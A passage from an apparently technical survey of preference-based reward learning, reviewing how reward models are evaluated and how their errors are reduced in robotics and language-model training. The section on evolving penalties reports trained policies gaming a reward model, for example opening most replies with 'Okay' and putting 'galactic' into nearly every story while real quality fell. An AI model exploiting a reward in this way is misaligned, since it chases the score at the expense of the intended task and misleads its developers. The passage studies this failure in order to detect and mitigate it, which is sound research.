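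If two equally likely actions have expert values of 2 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 1, the better action's probability rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two, and 95% after three. Wang and colleagues prove that every round improves the policy if the calculations are exact. The chain of policies takes some work to build, but researchers can reuse it for any number of reward models.

The method was tested on a small grid, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and on the half-cheetah. Each table cell gives the grid result first and the half-cheetah result second. The uninformative reward was constant in the grid and random for the half-cheetah.

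| Reward under test | TAC | Ranked policies |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| Uninformative reward | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.94 / −0.93 |

TAC could not distinguish the rewards with a bonus from the true reward, because all of them ranked expert attempts above weaker ones. Ranking a series of policies revealed the differences. Wang and colleagues also tested the distance measure from *STARC*, which is designed to ignore shaping. On the half-cheetah, however, the shaped reward was further from the true reward (0.67) than the reward with a small bonus was (0.25).

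These results show that the method can reproduce a quality ranking the researchers had assumed when they built the five rewards, but not that it predicts how policies trained on those rewards would perform. For example, a small bonus that lowers the score to 0.64 might not harm the best policy.

The method also depends on the recordings. Its policies range from the weaker one to the expert, so a reward that is wrong only about behaviour outside that range can still score close to 1. For example, none of the policies would move the spoon behind the head unless the weaker recordings contained something similar. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score is evidence of a reward's accuracy only on behaviour that the recordings cover.

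### What each test needs, and the evidence from robots

| Test | What it needs | Evidence that it predicts trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | Labelled comparisons | Language models and simulated robots, with mixed results |
| Reward variance | Unlabelled outputs from the current policy | Language models only |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Labelled comparisons and outputs from the current policy | Language models only, weak |
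| EPIC | The true reward and a broad set of state changes | A simulated maze |
| Ranked policies | Expert and weaker attempts, and new trials | None from policies trained on the tested rewards |

The robot results on accuracy resemble the plateau that Malik and colleagues found with language models. Accuracy predicted success across the wide range of reward models that Lee and colleagues tested, but not clearly among the more similar ones that Zhou and Biyik compared. A large difference in accuracy therefore helps predict which reward model will produce the more successful policy, but a small one is a poor reason to choose between them.

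Many robot researchers also report the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful attempts. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that only a test containing reversals can show whether a model recognises them.

EPIC is usually impossible to compute on a physical robot, and ranking policies requires an expert and additional trials. Reward variance would be easy to measure because it needs only the current policy's attempts and their scores. If those attempts were labeled, a developer could also use the recordings for the check Luo and colleagues used to predict whether wrong-drawer failures would increase.

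## What reduces the damage from reward errors?

Stopping training early limits the harm from a faulty reward. Resetting the objects that the instruction did not name removed one error from the drawer robot's reward. Neither method makes the reward model more accurate. Other remedies change which clips people compare, how confident the model's predictions are, or what people report besides their choice. Still others add penalties during training or remove the separate reward model.

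### Comparing what the robot does now

New comparisons can correct the reward for behaviour that earlier ones did not cover, but only if they show what the robot currently does. Many methods pick the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differ most. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that such pairs often lie outside the current policy's behaviour. If the toast robot no longer uses its gripper fingers, another comparison of two gripper attempts may bring the models' predictions closer together without affecting what the robot learns next. Choosing pairs from the most recent clips significantly improved PEBBLE, the online method that rescores its stored experience.

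Using recent clips is not always enough to improve performance. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks. QPA, which is built on recent clips, and PEBBLE both ended with an average success rate of 53%. QPA did better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%).

SENIOR chooses clips by how the robot's hand moves. It samples random pairs, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and from these selects pairs in which the hand moves in different directions. It also gives the policy a bonus for visiting places that are common in the comparison data but that the robot has rarely visited. Adding SENIOR to an existing method called MRN raised average success from 54% to 97%.

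Ni and colleagues then retrained policies in simulations matched to a physical arm and ran each method's best policy on the arm 20 times per task. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Method | Open door | Close door | Open box | Close box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| QPA | 30 | 95 | 35 | 35 |
| MRN | 55 | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| MRN with SENIOR | 85 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

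All four policies had opened the door at least 95% of the time in simulation, so the simulated scores did not show the large differences between them on the real arm. But each method had only one policy per task, and a policy from another training run might have transferred better or worse.

Ni and colleagues designed SENIOR partly to make comparisons easier for people, but in their simulated tests a program answered the comparisons. Easier comparisons make no difference to a program, so SENIOR's gains in those tests must have come from more informative clips and better exploration. Performance fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong.

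In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people watched 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and judged which video in each pair came closer to a reference posture. For the most evenly matched pairs, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

DAPPER uses these undecided answers to train a second network, which predicts whether a person could tell two policies apart. It then compares the current policy with earlier ones that the network predicts will look clearly different. DAPPER also trains a new policy from scratch after each reward update, because a policy that continues from the last one tends to move in similar ways. During training, 60% of the weight in the robot's reward goes to being distinguishable from earlier policies and 40% to the learned preference.

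DAPPER reached the target posture with the fewest comparisons in simulation, where the attempts were judged by a program that could not decide between similar ones. At the strictest setting, methods that compared attempts by a single policy did not reach the posture within 2,000 comparisons. DAPPER also failed when the researchers made the program even less able to tell attempts apart. The researchers also ran learned policies on a physical robot.

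Using only easy comparisons may leave out useful information. Metcalf and colleagues found that training on pairs with high agreement produced a worse walking policy than training on random pairs, possibly because near-ties teach a model to score similar clips alike. DAPPER uses undecided answers to choose later pairs but not to fit the reward. Neither robot study tested whether leaving out near-ties matters when people supply the labels throughout training. New comparisons also didn't fix the policies in Tien and colleagues' preliminary experiment.

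### Allowing for uncertainty in the reward

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a score gap of 1 into a predicted 73% preference for the higher-scoring clip, whether the model has learned from many similar clips or none. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) made the prediction depend on how certain the model is. They used their method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), to train a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops.

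REC trains five reward networks and takes the mean and standard deviation of their predictions at every step. Adding up the means gives a clip's score $\mu$. Adding up the squared standard deviations gives its variance $s^2$, on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. The predicted preference is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

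where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Suppose the scores differ by 1. If both clips have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts a 92% preference for the better one. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 64%. An answer that contradicts the prediction adds about 2.5 to the loss in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so one odd label matters less where the networks already disagree.

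Three further steps support this formula:

- A penalty keeps the average standard deviation near 0.05, since the networks could otherwise converge on identical predictions.
- The policy receives a random bonus that is larger where the networks disagree, which draws it towards behaviour that people have not yet judged.
- Before each update, the software tests every network on the newest answers and restarts the worst one.

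The bonus rewards behaviour for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, whereas pessimistic offline algorithms penalize such behaviour. The bonus makes sense only while new comparisons keep arriving to reduce that uncertainty.

Merk and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 scripted comparisons on the drone task and on a simulated walking task. The table shows the best average score during training, with the standard deviation over three runs.

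| Training method | Drone loops | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference method | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With the new formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| Full method, with restarts | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone task, the full method reached 88.4% of the score from the hand-written reward, against 55.2% for the standard method. Scores varied widely and there were only three runs, so this difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear how much each part contributes. Adding the bonus lowered the drone score and raised the walking score, while restarting a network did the reverse.

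The 88.4% score is also a doubtful measure, because the same hand-written reward supplied both the labels and the score. That reward favours motion around a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. The score therefore measures how well the method recovered this formula, not how a person would have judged the flight.

In a test of the method with human labels, one person judged 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave a usable answer for 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the person's choices matched the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same person had designed that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the mismatch. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to write as a reward for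 each step. But nobody measured how often this person would give the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent labels.

The policy trained on the human answers flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, so 1,000 human comparisons were enough for this manoeuvre. The policies from the hand-written reward and the standard preference method also flew the loops, so the real flights don't show which method is better. The researchers also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure-eight, for which they had written no reward, and flew it on the real drone.

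An ensemble can detect an error only where its members disagree, and five networks trained on the same labels may share a mistake. If all five had learned that the feeding robot's reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth, the standard deviation of their scores would be small and the method would treat the wrong score as reliable.

### Asking people why

If every comparison is between a large red cube and a small blue one, more comparisons can't show whether size or colour matters. A person could make this clear by adding a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models relied on colour as a shortcut, and their method, ReCouPLe, uses such reasons to correct this.

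Their model turns a recording into a vector $\phi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$, and the reward is the product $\phi \cdot \theta$. A language model turns the stated reason into a third vector, $\psi$. The method then splits the recording's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

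Training fits the preference using only the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ between the two recordings.

As a made-up example, let the first number in $\phi$ stand for size and the second for colour, with $\theta = (1, 1)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$. Handling a large red cube gives (1, 3) and a small blue one gives (0, 0), so the rewards are 4 and 0. The order is right, but three quarters of the gap comes from colour. If the colours are swapped, the large blue cube gets a reward of 1 and the small red one gets 3, so the order is wrong. The extra penalty pushes the second number towards the same value for both cubes, so that the comparison depends on size alone.

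The table shows accuracy on pairs with swapped colours. In training, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others.

| Training | Picking, two tasks, state inputs | Picking, four tasks, images | Pulling, four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task alone, no reasons | 54% | 17% | 5% |
| All tasks together, no reasons | 60% | 53% | 59% |
| All tasks together, with reasons | 82% | 96% | 98% |

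Part of the improvement with images came from training on tasks with opposite colour patterns, which makes colour a less reliable guide even without reasons. Most of the rest came from adding reasons. But with four tasks and state inputs, reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%.

Policies trained offline on the improved rewards also succeeded more often with the swapped colours. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking was 78%, compared with 54% without any. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

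A program supplied all of these reasons and always named the true cause. People may give a vague reason or leave out part of what influenced them. Even a correct reason can omit information the model needs. "The spoon gets closer to the mouth" is true of every frontal attempt by the feeding robot, but it would not by itself teach the model what to do once the spoon has passed the mouth. Hwang and colleagues have not tested the method on physical robots.

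### Penalising exploits during training

Some shortcuts become visible only once a policy starts to use them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search for them while a language model is training. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, with their reward scores.
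2. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new pattern as a penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list of penalties.
4. The software drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

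The policy learns from how each response compares with the average of 16 responses to the same prompt. If a response scored 0.3 above average because of a favoured phrase, and it is the only one penalised, it falls to about 0.2 below average. If all 16 responses use the phrase, the penalty lowers every score equally and has no effect on what the policy learns. The penalty therefore works best before a habit has spread to every response.

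Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling conversations and short stories. They measured quality with an outside benchmark that was not used in training. The table gives the best benchmark score during training and the average score late in training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
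| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the learned reward kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stopping training at the best moment would have preserved a counselling score of 3.69, but with the penalties the score peaked higher and then fell much less. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. A different grader also scored training with penalties higher, at 4.05 late in training compared with 3.59 without them.

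The researchers then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of about 30,000. In each new comparison, a good response without the known exploits beat one that used them. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy on the repaired model, it found mostly different exploits, and quality again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing.

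Retraining on known failures removed particular shortcuts but did not make the reward model safe to optimise, and the accuracy figure reflected neither result. Penalties also worked better with the retrained model, but they have a similar weakness, because they can target only patterns that already appear in the responses and that a language model recognises as undesirable. A robot version would need a judge that recognises such patterns on video, and in the drawer experiment Robometer and RoboReward could not reliably tell two drawers apart.

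### Learning without a separate reward model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. The method is based on the regret account of human choice, under which people prefer the clip whose actions have the higher total optimal advantage $A^{*}$.

To connect this advantage to a policy, they assume that the agent also gets a reward for keeping its actions varied, with a weight $\alpha$. The best policy $\pi^{*}$ then satisfies

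$$A^{*}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^{*}(a \mid s)$$

Replacing the advantage with this expression removes the reward from the preference formula. Without discounting, the result is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}}$$

Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the answers. Suppose two one-step clips start from the same state, $\alpha$ is 1, and the policy takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time. The formula predicts that 67% of people prefer the first. If 80% do, changing the policy's probabilities to 60% and 15% improves the fit.

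This also removes the undetermined constant that caused trouble for summed rewards. Adding a nonzero constant to every log-probability would make the probabilities add up to something other than 1, so the constant must be zero. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from people who choose exactly as the regret model predicts.

On simulated robot-arm tasks with image inputs, the method matched earlier approaches that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks. It scored poorly in the PrefMMT study, but that study omitted the method's usual pretraining and used only 100 labels per task.

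Recorded data still limit the method because many policies can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, including some that give high probability to actions that aren't in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term that favours recorded behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a KL penalty for the same kind of offline training.

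SP3O deals with unrecorded behaviour by collecting new comparisons throughout training. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, cut the current policy's attempts into short clips and ask several judges about each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefers the first clip, the estimated difference in return is

$$D = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The update then makes the actions in the first clip more likely if $D$ is positive and less likely if $D$ is negative. Each update can change the policy only by a limited amount.

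Their account of human choice differs from the regret model. It assumes that people add the reward within a clip to what they expect the current policy to earn afterwards. This asks less of them than imagining the best possible behaviour, but they still have to know roughly how well the robot will carry on. Assmus and colleagues show that the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

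$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a clip, $N$ is the total number of steps people watch, and $\nu$ is their largest possible error about the future. Longer clips reduce the second term because less depends on people's guesses about the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 96% of that error remains for clips of 5 steps and 61% for clips of 50. But the same viewing time covers a tenth as many 50-step clips, which makes the first term about three times as large. In tests on the half-cheetah, the best clip length increased with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts.

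On three simulated bodies, SP3O did best at the longest attempts for at least one of the three clip lengths tested. All the methods it was compared with also worked without a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the reward model helps.

It also used far more answers than people could give. With 1,000-step attempts and 50-step clips, the set-up implies 900 pairs per update and 50 simulated answers per pair. Over 100 updates, that makes 4.5 million answers, or about 5,000 hours of work at four seconds each. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robot task. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that a learned preference model could supply the answers, but that would bring back some of the problems they set out to avoid.

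### When a separate reward model helps

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses when each route leads to a better policy. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on comparisons much as contrastive preference learning trains robots. The theory covers single-choice tasks and measures success by the true reward minus a KL penalty.

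With unlimited data, the answer depends on what the two networks are able to represent:

| Reward network can represent the true reward | Policy network can represent the best policy | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Separate reward model, or a tie |
| No | Yes | Direct learning, or a tie |
| No | No | Either, depending on the task |

In the second case, the separate reward model is correct, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the limited policy network can represent. Direct learning instead finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. In the third case, the limited reward network loses information that the policy network could have used. When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, but direct learning with fresh comparisons can outperform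 both.

When data is limited, learning a separate reward model can work better than training a policy directly on comparisons, even if both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two successive choices, where the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The number of comparisons needed to learn this reward grows with $k \log d$. A policy must also account for the possible outcomes of the second choice, which can involve all the features, so the number of comparisons it needs grows with $d$. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these numbers are about 92 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. In tests with a small language model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward learning had the advantage as data became scarce.

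In many robot tasks, as in this example, success is easier to judge than the right actions are to find. It is simple to judge whether the toast is on the plate, but the right first movement depends on everything that follows. This suggests that separate reward models have an advantage when comparisons are few, though the theory doesn't cover long sequences of actions.

Direct learning doesn't remove reward error either. A DPO policy is the best possible policy for the scores implied by its own probabilities, and those scores can be wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest judging both routes by the same quantity:

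$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \hat\pi}\Big[\big((r(y) - r(y')) - (\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the learned or implied one, and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$ that the policy network can represent. The outputs $y$ and $y'$ come from that final policy, so a developer can't calculate the error from a test set collected before training.
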